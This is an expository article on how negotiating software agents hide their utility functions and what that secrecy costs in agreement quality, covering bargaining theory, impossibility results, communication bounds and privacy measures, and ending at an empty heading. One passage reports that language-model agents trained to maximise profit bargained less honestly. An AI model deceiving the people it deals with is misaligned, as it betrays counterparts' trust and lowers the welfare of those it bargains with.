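# Keeping utility functions private in automated negotiation, and what it costs in the quality of agreements

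## What negotiating agents hide, and how agreements are judged

Automated negotiation is bargaining by software. Agents acting for people or organisations exchange proposals until they reach an agreement or give up, over matters such as the price of a service, the time of a meeting or the design of a product. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long marketplace called Project Deal, in which about seventy people told Claude agents what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices, and then stepped aside. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000, as Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Should Know What?*

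To bargain well, an agent needs information that a counterpart could use against it. Erdogan and colleagues give the example of a buyer who would like to pay $500 but would go to $1,000 if necessary. The buyer's agent needs the higher figure to know when to walk away, but a seller's agent that learned it could push the price toward $1,000. Most negotiating agents therefore keep their preferences private. But the best joint agreement depends on what everyone wants, so hiding preferences makes that agreement harder to find.

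### Issues, utilities and reservation values

A negotiation covers one or more issues, such as price, delivery date and warranty, and a possible agreement fixes a value for each. Ten issues with ten values each give ten billion possible agreements. Fujita (2011) uses this example in *Automated Multi-Agent Negotiation Protocols for Highly Nonlinear Utility Space* to show that an agent often cannot work out even its own preferences by considering every possible agreement one at a time.

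An agent's utility function gives every possible agreement a number saying how much the agent values it. The simplest kind is additive, and *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) sets it out in its usual form. The agent scores the value agreed on each issue between 0 and 1, multiplies the score by the issue's weight, and adds up the results:

U(x) = w₁V₁(x₁) + w₂V₂(x₂) + … + wₘVₘ(xₘ)

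Here x is the agreement, each V is the agent's scoring rule for one issue, and the weights w sum to 1. Both sides usually know the issues and their possible values, but the weights and scoring rules are private.

Additive utility assumes that the value of one issue does not depend on the others, but it often does. In Fujita's example, car designers cannot value a carburettor without knowing which engine goes with it. In *An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information*, Li, Vo and Kowalczyk (2012) describe a research group that is choosing computers and whose preference for an operating system depends on the processor. Fujita models such interdependent preferences with constraints. One constraint might add 55 points if issue 1 lies between 3 and 7 and issue 2 lies between 4 and 6, and the utility of an agreement is the total points from the constraints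 it satisfies. The resulting utility function has many separate peaks. Secrecy then does more harm to the quality of agreements, because a short list of weights no longer describes an agent's preferences, and a small change to an agreement the agent likes may produce one it dislikes.

The last private quantity is the reservation value, the lowest utility (or worst price) an agent will accept rather than walk away. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who can get a kilogram of rice elsewhere for $2.00 and a seller who can sell it elsewhere for $1.00. Any price in between leaves both better off. But *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) points out that when both limits are private, neither side knows whether such a range exists or how wide it is.

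### Taking turns

Most automated negotiations between two agents follow the alternating-offers protocol, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982. One agent proposes a complete agreement, and the other accepts it, makes a counterproposal or leaves. They take turns until one accepts, one leaves or the deadline passes. If they reach no agreement, each gets its no-deal utility. For three or more agents, *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes the usual extension, in which any agent may accept the latest offer or make a new one.

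Some models also shrink the value of an agreement with every round, which gives agents a reason to settle early. Rubinstein showed that rational agents under these conditions reach essentially the division that the mathematician John Nash had derived from general principles in 1950. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) uses this connection as its benchmark for efficiency. Rubinstein assumed that the agents knew each other's preferences, but software agents usually see only each other's offers. These offers still reveal some information, which agents use for opponent modelling, the attempt to estimate another agent's preferences or reservation value from its behaviour.

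### Why agents hide their utilities, and from whom

An agent that knows which agreements its opponent will accept can exploit that knowledge by choosing the one that is best for itself. According to the literature review *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), this is why agents often keep their acceptance rules secret.

The danger depends on the opponent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five language models that bargained against copies of themselves, and found that the side knowing both reservation prices usually did worse than the side knowing only its own, the reverse of what bargaining theory predicts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a buyer who did not know the seller's limit took about 70% of the gains against an informed seller. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, got a similar result in simulated car purchases,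 where sellers who received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities tended to accommodate them without asking for enough in return. Relying on this would be rash, because some of the newer models that Erdogan and colleagues tested later in 2026 did exploit what they knew. In markets that gave the second agent more room to extract value, telling both GPT-6 Sol agents each other's exact valuations instead of only the rankings raised the second agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total and cut the first agent's by 22.5.

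A second reason for privacy is that what an agent reveals now can weaken its position in later negotiations. In Fujita's example, several companies design a car together, and a company that reveals more than its partners enters the next negotiation at a disadvantage. *Curiosity-Aware Bargaining* (Buron, Ductor and Guessoum, 2016) describes "curious" agents, which bargain to collect data for later use. A curious agent's best plan is to keep the talks going as long as possible and then refuse the deal. The paper also models a "secretive" buyer that counts each of its own offers as a loss of information, so the price it is willing to pay falls as it bargains. It gives up sooner than an ordinary buyer and can lose a deal that would have suited both sides.

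The person or firm behind the agent may also want confidentiality for its own sake. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) gives the example of a user, Alice, who has a private budget of $3,000 for health insurance. A cryptographic proof keeps the insurer from reading the figure directly, but her agent's offers may still reveal it.

An agent may need to guard its private information against mediators and outside observers as well as its counterpart. Many protocols use a mediator, a third party or program that proposes or selects agreements. Buron and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party collect both reservation prices and let the bargaining start only if they overlap. This avoids negotiations that cannot succeed, but it gives the third party both prices, and Fujita warns that a mediator might leak what it learns. An outside observer, such as a rival supplier or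 the operator of a marketplace, may read the messages without taking part in the negotiation. A protocol that protects an agent from one of these parties can leave it exposed to another. For example, encrypting the messages between two agents stops a rival supplier from reading them but hides nothing from the counterpart.

### Judging an agreement

Suppose agents A and B negotiate over price, delivery and warranty, and each issue goes wholly to one of them, so there are eight possible agreements. A's weights are 0.6 for price, 0.3 for delivery and 0.1 for warranty. B's are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. An agent's utility is the sum of the weights of the issues it wins, and both get 0 if they fail to agree.

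| A wins | A's utility | B's utility | Social welfare | Nash product | Pareto-efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Price | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.48 | Yes |
| Delivery | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.21 | No |
| Warranty | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 | No |
| Price and delivery | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Price and warranty | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.21 | No |
| Delivery and warranty | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.08 | No |
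| Everything | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | Yes |

An agreement is Pareto-efficient if no other agreement makes one agent better off without making another worse off. This is a weak test, since four of the eight agreements are Pareto-efficient, including the two in which one agent takes everything. Two agreements have the highest social welfare, the sum of the utilities, at 1.4 each. The Nash product, which multiplies the agents' gains over their no-deal utilities, is higher for the more even of these two, in which A wins only price. Another advantage over the sum is that doubling all of one agent's utilities does not change which agreement has the highest Nash product. The Nash product is a less dependable guide when issues are interdependent, because, as Fujita shows, several agreements can then tie for the highest product and all of them may be poor in social welfare or fairness.

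Researchers often compare protocols by their optimality rate, which is the social welfare a protocol reaches divided by the highest social welfare an optimiser finds when it knows all the utility functions. If A wins delivery and warranty, the rate is 0.6 / 1.4, or 43%. In large negotiations, this highest value is an estimate. Fujita could not check every agreement, so he used simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse step to escape a local peak.

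The failure rate, the share of negotiations that end without agreement, should be reported alongside any average over completed deals. In one experiment by Cosentino and colleagues, giving both sides a ranked list of the other's priorities raised average welfare among completed deals from 1.100 to 1.165 and brought the deals closer to Pareto-efficiency, but failures rose from 5 to 13 in a hundred. If each failure counts as zero, average welfare was higher without the lists, at about 1.05 compared with 1.01. Which condition looks better therefore depends on whether the average includes failures. The failure rates are too noisy to conclude that the lists did harm, since a companion experiment without lists also had 13 failures in a hundred.

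The value of an agreement can also depend on how long it takes to reach. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports on 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between language models, 98.9% of which ended in agreement. The agents captured 95.4% of the available surplus when delay cost nothing. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and when delay was costly, it destroyed between 21% and 34% of the surplus.

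### What neither agent can see

Suppose A and B settle on the agreement in which A wins delivery and warranty and B wins price. Their utilities are 0.4 and 0.2. If they swapped, so that A won price and B won the other two, their utilities would be 0.6 and 0.8. The original agreement loses more than half of the available value, but neither agent can tell this from its own weights.

A knows that it has 0.4 and would rather have price. But if B's weights were 0.8 for price and 0.1 for each of the other issues, the same deal would give B 0.8, and the total of 1.2 would be the highest possible. A can't tell the two cases apart, because its own numbers are the same in both. B is in the same position. It has only 0.2, but if A's weights were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the deal would give A 0.9 and no other agreement would have a higher total. A low utility may only mean that the other side did well, so an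 agent needs to know something about the other's preferences to recognise waste.

### Two ways to lose value

Secrecy can lead to a bad agreement even when nobody lies. Suppose A and B take turns making offers. Each works down its own list of agreements, starting with its favourite, and accepts any offer at least as good for it as the one it would make next. A asks for everything, and so does B. A then asks for price and delivery, and B offers A price alone. A refuses because it is about to ask for price and warranty, which is worth 0.7 to it, while price alone is worth 0.6. It does not know that its proposal would leave B with only 0.3. B refuses that proposal and offers A delivery alone. With one more turn, A would propose to take price alone and B would accept. But if the deadline allows only six offers, A must take delivery or nothing, so A ends with 0.3 and B with 0.7. Both would have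 done better if A had accepted price alone when B offered it. This is search loss, the value lost by looking for an agreement with little information.

Strategic loss comes from agents that misreport to gain an advantage. Suppose a mediator asks the same agents for their weights and picks the agreement with the highest Nash product. If both are honest, A gets price, and the utilities are 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. But A can do better by understating its interest in price and reporting weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The mediator then gives A price and delivery, which are worth 0.9 under A's true weights, and B gets 0.5. If B expects this, it can overstate its interest in price and report 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The mediator then gives A only delivery, so A gets 0.3 and B gets 0.7. B does better than the 0.5 it would have got by reporting honestly while A lied, but both agents are worse off than if both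 had told the truth.

The two stories end in the same agreement, with an optimality rate of 71%, but their problems need different remedies. A longer deadline, or a truthful hint that price matters most to A, would have fixed the first. In the second, the agents had already answered every question the mediator asked, and more questions would have invited more false answers. Those agents needed a reason to be honest, and impossibility results limit how far any set of rules can provide one.

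Research on automated negotiation has often focused on either the search for good deals or misreporting, and left the other aside. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Using Similarity Criteria to Make Issue Trade-Offs in Automated Negotiations*, acknowledge misreporting but concentrate on search. They give the example of a customer who is equally happy to pay more for early delivery or less for late delivery, while the supplier can accept only the first. An agent that lowers its demands on each issue separately will not find that deal. Li and colleagues likewise attribute inefficient agreements to agents that do not know each other's preferences and so fail to explore options good for both. Miceli-Barone and colleagues provide evidence of losses from strategic behaviour. They trained copies of a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise their own profit as buyer and seller. The trained agents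 bargained harder and less honestly, and produced less total welfare than the untrained ones.

Disclosure can help agents find good trades, but it can also make them bargain so hard that trades fail. Erdogan and colleagues had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents trade resources, first telling each agent how the other ranked the resources and then giving the exact values. With two resources, where a good trade is easy to find, the exact values lowered the gains from 97.2% of the maximum to 88.4%. With ten, where there are far more possible trades, they raised the gains from 63.8% to 80.4%. The harm was larger in auctions with three buyers and three sellers, where gains fell from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1% when Claude Opus 5.5 agents learned everyone's exact values and costs. The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but sellers asked for more above their costs, buyers bid further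 below what the goods were worth to them, and trades that would have benefited both sides fell through.

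## What theory says cannot be had at once

An ideal protocol would let two agents trade whenever both could gain, make honesty each agent's best policy, let agents who expected to lose stay out, and require no money from outsiders. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no protocol can do all of this when a buyer and a seller hide their reservation values and cannot be sure that a worthwhile deal exists.

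### One proof for every protocol

The revelation principle makes it manageable to prove something about every possible protocol, whether agents take turns, submit sealed bids or chat for an hour. In an equilibrium of any protocol, neither agent expects to gain by changing its own strategy alone. A mediator can replace the protocol by asking each agent privately for its reservation value, working out how an agent with that value would have played, and carrying out the result. Lying to this mediator has the same effect as playing the original protocol as if one had a different value. Since the agents were in equilibrium, neither expects to gain by doing so.

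Any outcome a protocol reaches in equilibrium can therefore also be reached in an equilibrium where agents report honestly. If no honest-report protocol can reach some goal, no other protocol can, however it limits what agents reveal. The principle covers only outcomes. The imagined mediator learns both reservation values, which the original protocol may have kept hidden, and must use them as promised.

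### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

The theorem concerns one seller with one object and one buyer. Each knows its own reservation price, here called the seller's cost and the buyer's value. Each treats the other's price as a random draw, independent of its own, from a known range in which every figure is possible. Both care only about expected profit, not risk. If the two ranges overlap, no protocol can guarantee trade exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, unless someone subsidises the protocol or forces the buyer and seller to take part.

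The proof is easiest to follow when the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. One way to make agents honest is to give each of them the whole gain from the trade. If the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller's cost is 0.5, the buyer pays 0.5 and the seller receives 0.8. An agent's report then affects whether the trade happens but not the price it faces, so it has no reason to lie. But the seller receives 0.3 more than the buyer pays, which someone else has to supply. Averaged over all pairs, including those that do not trade, the shortfall is 1/6, which equals the average gain from trade.

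The organiser cannot recover all of the money through entry fees. A fee that rose with an agent's value would give agents a reason to lie again, so every buyer has to pay the same fee. But a buyer with a value near 0 almost never trades and would refuse to pay anything, as would a seller with a cost near 1. When the ranges overlap only partly, fees can raise some money but never enough.

Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) prove the theorem this way in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, and also show why no other payment scheme would be cheaper. A buyer with a value of 0.8 can imitate one with a value of 0.7 and earn 0.1 more than that buyer on each purchase. A scheme that gets agents to report honestly must leave the first buyer at least that much better off than the second, and the amount depends only on how often the second buyer trades. Two such schemes that produce the same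 trades therefore give agents the same expected profits, apart from a fixed fee.

Taking turns making offers does not help. Ausubel and colleagues point out that when both agents discount the future at the same rate, delay takes the place of failure. A guaranteed trade that has lost a fifth of its value to delay is worth the same as an 80% chance of trading now.

The theorem depends on doubt about whether a deal is possible. If every possible pair of seller and buyer could make a deal, a fixed price between the seller's highest possible cost and the buyer's lowest possible value works for everyone. A fixed price also works for agents who know each other's reservation values and hide only how impatient they are. Myerson and Satterthwaite give another exception, for values with gaps between them. Suppose the seller's cost is equally likely to be 1 or 4, and the buyer's value is equally likely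 to be 0 or 3. Trading at a price of 2 whenever both are willing then achieves every worthwhile trade. But if every figure in between has even a small chance of occurring, no protocol can achieve every worthwhile trade.

### How much the best protocol loses

In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple auction in which a buyer and a seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise, they do not trade.

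Honest agents would make every worthwhile trade under this rule, but each can improve its price by shading its offer. Suppose values and costs again lie evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller asks for two-thirds of its cost plus 1/4. Its asking prices are then spread evenly upwards from 1/4. A buyer with value v who raises its offer p slightly gains v − p from each extra seller it reaches. But it also pays half of the increase on every deal it would have made anyway. The two effects balance when

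v − p = ½(p − ¼), which gives p = ⅔v + 1/12

The same calculation for the seller yields the asking price assumed at the start, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. If the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller's cost is 0.5, the buyer offers 0.617, the seller asks 0.583, and they trade at 0.60. If the buyer's value is instead 0.7, it offers only 0.55 and the deal fails, although a trade would have gained them 0.2 in total. In general, the agents trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4.

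The expected gain is 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no equilibrium of any voluntary, unsubsidised protocol does better in this setting. 44% of the worthwhile deals fail, but these are the deals with the least to gain, so the share of value lost is much smaller.

The table compares the auction with a fixed price of 1/2 and with a broker who runs the only trading channel and maximises their own profit.

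| Rule | When agents trade | Worthwhile deals made | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agents, split the difference | Value exceeds cost | 100% | 100% |
| Strategic agents, split the difference | Value exceeds cost by at least 1/4 | 56% | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Cost is below 1/2 and value above it | 50% | 75% |
| Profit-maximising broker | Value exceeds cost by at least 1/2 | 25% | 50% |

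The fixed price does well for a rule that needs only a yes or a no from each agent. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows more generally that if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, a fixed price can achieve at least half of the possible gains despite private information. Myerson and Satterthwaite's broker has to block trades to make money, so a mediator's own interests can reduce the gains from trade more than the agents' secrecy does.

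The figure of 84% also assumes that the agents settle on these strategies. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes infinitely many other equilibria, some of which produce no gains. For instance, if the buyer always offers 0 and the seller always asks for 1, neither can gain by changing only its own offer. People seem to avoid the worst equilibria. In the eight experiments in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, the subjects captured a large part of the gains and behaved roughly as in the equilibrium worked out above.

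Another weakness is that the agents must walk away from deals they know to be good. If they see each other's offers, they can work out each other's exact value or cost. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that in 7 out of 32 encounters the offers reveal a gain that the rules prevent the agents from taking. The agents would then want to reopen the talks. But if they expected to be able to, they would lose less by shading their first offers, and the strategies behind the 84% would no longer be an equilibrium. Agents would still shade their offers if encryption hid them.

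### Misreporting whole utility functions

When agents report their full utility functions to a mediator that maximises the Nash product, the damage from lying depends on what they can lie about.

If two agents are dividing a single good, such as money, both want more of it. An agent can misreport only how quickly the value it places on each additional amount falls as its share grows, which economists treat as a measure of risk aversion. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, works through an example with two goods that reduces to the same question. Agent 1's utility is the square root of its share of the total, and agent 2's utility equals its share. The Nash product is highest when agent 1 gets a third, but if agent 1 claims that its utility also equals its share, it gets half.

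This is an instance of a result that Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian published in 1979. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) explains that each agent does best to claim the least risk-averse utility function that the rules allow, whatever the other agent reports. With a single good, both agents make the same claim and the mediator divides the good equally, as it could have done without their reports. The result depends on a rule that agents cannot claim to enjoy risk. Gómez drops this rule and finds many equilibria, in which agent 1 gets anything from a quarter to a half. Gómez also finds that an agent that can commit to its claim first has the advantage.

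With several goods, agents can also lie about which ones they prefer. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, found that such lies can be harmless when the goods are divisible. The equilibria of the game in which both agents can lie include the allocations that honest agents would reach in a market where both had the same budget.

For example, suppose agents A and B from the earlier example can split an issue between them. A's true weights are 0.6 for price, 0.3 for delivery and 0.1 for warranty, and B's are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If both claim to care equally about all three issues, the Nash solution gives each the equivalent of one and a half issues, but many divisions tie. If the agents can break the tie themselves, A takes price and half of delivery, worth 0.75 to it, and B takes the rest, worth 0.65. Neither can gain from a different lie, because the Nash solution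 guarantees each agent at least half of what it claims everything is worth. An agent that claims equal weights therefore always gets at least one and a half issues, whatever the other claims. The total of 1.4 is the same as with honest reports, which would have given each agent 0.7.

Both agents have hidden their weights from the mediator and still reached a Pareto-efficient agreement. But that depended on how they broke the tie, and to break it well they needed to know what each really wanted. At an equilibrium, neither agent would change its report alone, but Sobel's result does not explain how agents with private preferences would find that equilibrium. Kıbrıs notes that other outcomes of such lying may not be Pareto-efficient, as when A and B lied but could not split issues.

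Lying is easiest when only one side's preferences are secret. *Lying in negotiations*, a forum post, gives an argument that applies to any rule for computing an agreement from reported utilities. An agent that knows its honest opponent's utility function can work out which agreement each possible report would produce, then report whichever utility function leads to the agreement it wants. The post suggests hiding one's own utility function as a defence, because the liar must then guess which lie will work. Another defence is to toss a coin to choose which agent dictates the whole agreement. This removes the reason to lie, but if A and B did it, the winner would take everything and the total would be only 1.0.

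Designers of software agents face the same choice between honesty and efficiency. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the example of two cars approaching an intersection. Each car's lane shows where it is going, but its "worth", or how much it values getting through, is private. The agents declare their worths before they negotiate, and the declared figures become the baseline for calculating utilities. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare a "strict" mechanism, which is more stable, with a "tolerant" one, which is more efficient and so wastes less utility in its agreements. A mechanism is stable if designers have no reason to replace the recommended strategy with a manipulative one.

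### What honest agents must still communicate

Even honest agents can need an enormous amount of communication to find the best agreement. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, studied agents who divide a set of items and can compensate each other with money. If the value of one item depends on which others an agent has, a full description of its preferences needs a number for every possible bundle, which is 2^L − 1 numbers for L items, or more than a billion for 30 items. One might expect a well-planned conversation to need far fewer, since it could skip bundles that have no chance of being chosen.

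Nisan and Segal proved that any conversation that finds the agreement with the highest social welfare must also reveal supporting prices, at which each agent wants what the agreement gives it. Suppose A wins the price issue, B wins delivery and warranty, and someone announces prices of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for the three issues. If A is content with the price issue alone and B with the other two, no other agreement has higher social welfare. Neither agent has stated its exact weights, but A has revealed that the price issue is worth at least 0.4 to it and the other two at most 0.3 each.

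One price for each issue is enough here because the issues are independent. If they interact, the agents may need a separate price for every bundle. The hardest cases are pairs of agents whose preferences mirror each other, so that every division gives the same total utility. The price of each bundle must then equal an agent's exact value for it, so the negotiation reveals as much as a complete description of one agent's utility function.

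Accepting a somewhat worse agreement does not remove the need for extensive communication. Two agents can always secure half of the highest possible total value by giving everything to the one that values the whole set more. Guaranteeing any more than half for 30 items can require at least 155 million bits of communication in the worst case. Nisan and Segal also found probability distributions for which the average is as bad, but they do not claim that the distributions are realistic.

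Some kinds of preferences are much easier to handle. If the items are substitutes, one price per item is enough, and agents can find those prices with a manageable amount of communication. If each extra item adds less value than the one before, finding the exact best division can still take exponentially many messages, but the agents can secure at least half of the maximum by going through the items one at a time and giving each to whoever gains most from it. If the items are identical, a short exchange gets arbitrarily close to the best division. Items that are worth more together, like an engine and the carburettor that fits it, fall outside these easy cases.

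The bound applies to what agents must send. If a mediator received the messages and passed on only the result, the other agent would learn much less, but still something.

### What the agreement gives away

Suppose a mediator runs the split-the-difference auction, keeps the offers secret and announces only that the trade will happen at 0.60. A seller that asked for 0.583 can work out that the buyer offered 0.617. If the buyer followed the equilibrium strategy, its value is exactly 0.80. If the auction fails, a seller with a cost of 0.5 still learns that the buyer's value is below 0.75.

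The fixed price of 1/2 reveals much less. After a sale, the seller knows only that the buyer's value is at least 1/2. In this setting, the fixed price captures 75% of the possible gains, compared with 84% under the less private rule.

Agreements on several issues leak information in the same way. Suppose a mediator receives honest reports and gives A only the price issue because that division has the highest Nash product. A can then infer that B cares at most twice as much about warranty as about delivery, since otherwise giving A delivery as well would have produced a higher product.

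Any protocol whose result depends on private preferences discloses something about them through that result. An agent that knows its own report and the protocol's rule can exclude any opponent preferences that would have led to a different result. A result that depended on nobody's preferences would disclose nothing, but it would sometimes leave an agent worse off than walking away. Agents can agree on terms that suit both sides without learning anything only if everyone knew beforehand that those terms would suit both.

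### When the limits lapse

If agents are honest, the Myerson-Satterthwaite limit no longer applies, but Nisan and Segal's bound still does, and the agreement itself still discloses information about their utility functions. It is also hard to make sure that the other side is honest. *Lying in negotiations* suggests inspecting an opponent's code or history, but code that proves an agent's honesty may also reveal its utility function.

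Subsidies can give agents a reason to be honest. *Paying the Expected Externality for a Price Quote Achieves Bargaining Efficiency* (Chatterjee, Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1978) proposes paying each agent the benefit that its offer is expected to bring the other. Agents then quote their true reservation prices and make every worthwhile trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe a related scheme that needs no outside money, but some agents who already know their own values would expect to lose by taking part. A company could impose this scheme on two of its departments, but independent agents who expected to lose would decline. The scheme that gives each side the whole gain from trade is also vulnerable to collusion. The buyer could report a value of 1 and the seller a cost of 0, and they could then share the largest possible subsidy.

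Traders gain less from misreporting in large markets, because one trader's offer has little effect on the price. Ausubel and colleagues report that in markets with m buyers and m sellers, misreporting shrinks in proportion to 1/m and the lost value in proportion to 1/m², so doubling the number of traders cuts the loss to about a quarter. But more agents do not make complicated bundles easier to divide. With N agents, selling everything to the highest bidder guarantees only 1/N of the maximum total value, and Nisan and Segal show that guaranteeing more takes exponentially many messages when there are many more items than agents.

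Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently risk-averse or if their wealth affects their preferences strongly enough. An agent programmed to maximise its expected profit has neither feature, so the original theorem applies to it.

Linking several issues can have different effects. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) treats a negotiation over two assets as a minimal departure from the classic sale, yet each agent already has three private numbers instead of one. A simpler example shows why the no-deal outcome matters. Two agents negotiate over two issues and can also pay each other. Each agent's weight on issue 1 is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the rest of its weight is on issue 2. If A controls issue 1 and B controls issue 2 without a deal, the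 only useful deal is a swap, which is worthwhile when B's weight on issue 1 is higher than A's. This has the same structure as the sale of a single object, so the same impossibility applies.

Now suppose that neither agent controls anything and both get 0 if they fail to agree. Giving each agent the whole gain would cost an outsider 4/3 on average. An agent with equal weights has the least to gain, but even it would expect 5/4 from the scheme. The organiser can therefore charge each agent an entry fee of 2/3, which recovers the full cost and leaves both willing to take part. The same reasoning works for a single issue that neither agent controls, so the limit no longer applies because both agents would lose by failing to agree, regardless of the number of issues.

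## How disclosure is measured

Comparing protocols on privacy requires a measure of how much each one discloses. Researchers have proposed several, but Savaux, Vion and colleagues observed in *Utilitarian Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2016) that none was widely used. They also pointed out that agents lose privacy when they propose a solution, not when the others accept it. Two negotiations can therefore end in the same agreement after disclosing very different amounts.

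### Counting disclosed agreements

The simplest measure counts the possible agreements whose utility an agent has disclosed. This count is the agent's revealed area, and dividing it by the number of all possible agreements gives the revealed rate. Fujita uses both to compare protocols in which agents submit regions of acceptable agreements as bids to a mediator.

The revealed rate can greatly understate what an observer learns. Suppose price and delivery date can each take ten values, and an agent's utility is additive, so that every agreement is worth a price part plus a delivery part. There are 100 possible agreements, but 19 disclosed utilities are enough to work out the rest. The agent discloses its utility for each of the ten prices with the first delivery date, and for the first price with each of the other nine dates. Then, for any other agreement,

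U(price i, date j) = U(price i, date 1) + U(price 1, date j) − U(price 1, date 1)

If the three utilities on the right are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the one on the left must be 0.6. A revealed rate of 19% can therefore mean complete disclosure. But an agent could disclose 90 utilities, covering every agreement at nine of the ten prices, and an observer would still not know the utility of any agreement at the tenth price. With more issues, the revealed rate can understate disclosure even more. With ten issues of ten values each, 91 well-chosen utilities determine all ten billion.

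An observer can fill the gaps this way only if it knows the utility function is additive. Fujita studied interdependent issues, for which the revealed rate is easier to defend. Even there, each constraint adds the same number of points to every agreement in a block, so an observer that knew this could guess some undisclosed utilities from neighbouring ones.

The count also omits what an agent discloses by not bidding. If agents bid only on agreements they value above some threshold, the absence of a bid suggests that the agreement is worth less than that to the agent. The count also gives an agreement nobody would choose the same weight as one that reveals the agent's reservation value, although Matsui's *A Study on Negotiation for Revealed Information* lets agents set a separate privacy cost for each utility they publish.

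### Counting what remains possible

In *Valuations of Possible States (VPS)*, Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues (2005) measure privacy loss through what an observer believes about an agent. Their framework treats the agent's private information as one state from a list of possible states. For example, if agents are arranging a meeting for 9 a.m. or 4 p.m. and can be free or busy at each time, each agent has four possible states. The observer starts with a probability for every state and revises the probabilities as messages arrive. The agent puts a value on what others believe about it, and its privacy loss is the fall in that value during the negotiation.

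The framework lets each agent decide how to value its privacy, because people want to hide different things. When a group orders lunch, one person may want to hide which restaurant they prefer, while another may want everyone to know they are vegetarian. Maheswaran and colleagues showed that the framework could also express older measures, such as the size of the smallest coalition that could work out an agent's costs exactly by pooling its members' knowledge.

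For their experiments, they used three general measures:

- the number of states the observer has not ruled out
- the chance that an observer guessing at random among those states would be wrong
- the entropy, or uncertainty in bits, which falls by one bit each time the number of equally likely states halves

Each measure was applied both to the whole state and to one part at a time, and the results were rescaled so that 0 meant no loss of privacy and 1 meant complete loss.

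The three measures can give very different results for the same disclosure. Suppose B rates the importance of price and of delivery from 1 to 10. That gives 100 possible states, which A at first considers equally likely. If A learns B's price rating, ten states remain. A has ruled out 90 of the 99 wrong states, a 91% loss of privacy. The entropy falls from 6.64 bits to 3.32, a loss of 50%. But the chance that A guesses wrongly falls only from 99% to 90%, a loss of 9%. Maheswaran and colleagues note that an observer starting with 10,000 states would have to narrow them to 20 before the guessing measure showed a loss of 5%.

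The table also shows two other things A might learn. In the bottom row, A becomes 90% sure of one state but cannot rule out any of the others, which split the remaining 10% equally.

| What A learns | States ruled out | Entropy lost | Improvement in A's best guess | Ratings ruled out, averaged over the two issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's price rating | 91% | 50% | 9% | 50% |
| B's two ratings are equal | 91% | 50% | 9% | 0% |
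| One state is 90% likely | 0% | 83% | 90% | 0% |

Every column uses a scale from 0% to 100%, but the columns rank the three disclosures differently. The disclosure in the bottom row is the smallest loss of privacy when measured by the number of states ruled out, and the largest when measured by entropy. No formula converts one column into another, because each discards information that the others use. A protocol can therefore be more private than its rival under one measure and less private under another.

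The entropy column uses the general formula, −Σ p log₂ p, which allows for unequal probabilities. The entropy and guessing measures in Maheswaran and colleagues' experiments treat all remaining states as equally likely, so they would show no loss in the bottom row. Measuring one issue at a time misses the fact that B's ratings are equal, even though knowing this would help A propose a trade between price and delivery. The revealed rate could be 0% in all three rows, since A might have inferred everything from B's offers without B disclosing any utility.

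None of these measures reflects how useful the information is. Suppose a buyer's limit is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 100, and a seller with no costs makes one final offer. Learning whether the limit is odd or even halves the number of possibilities, as does learning whether it is above $50, so either fact reveals one bit. But the seller's expected profit is $25.50 with neither fact, $25.75 with the first and $32 with the second. Some buyers benefit from the second disclosure, because a seller who knows that the limit is at most $50 asks for about $25 instead of about $50.

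### Testing what an observer can infer

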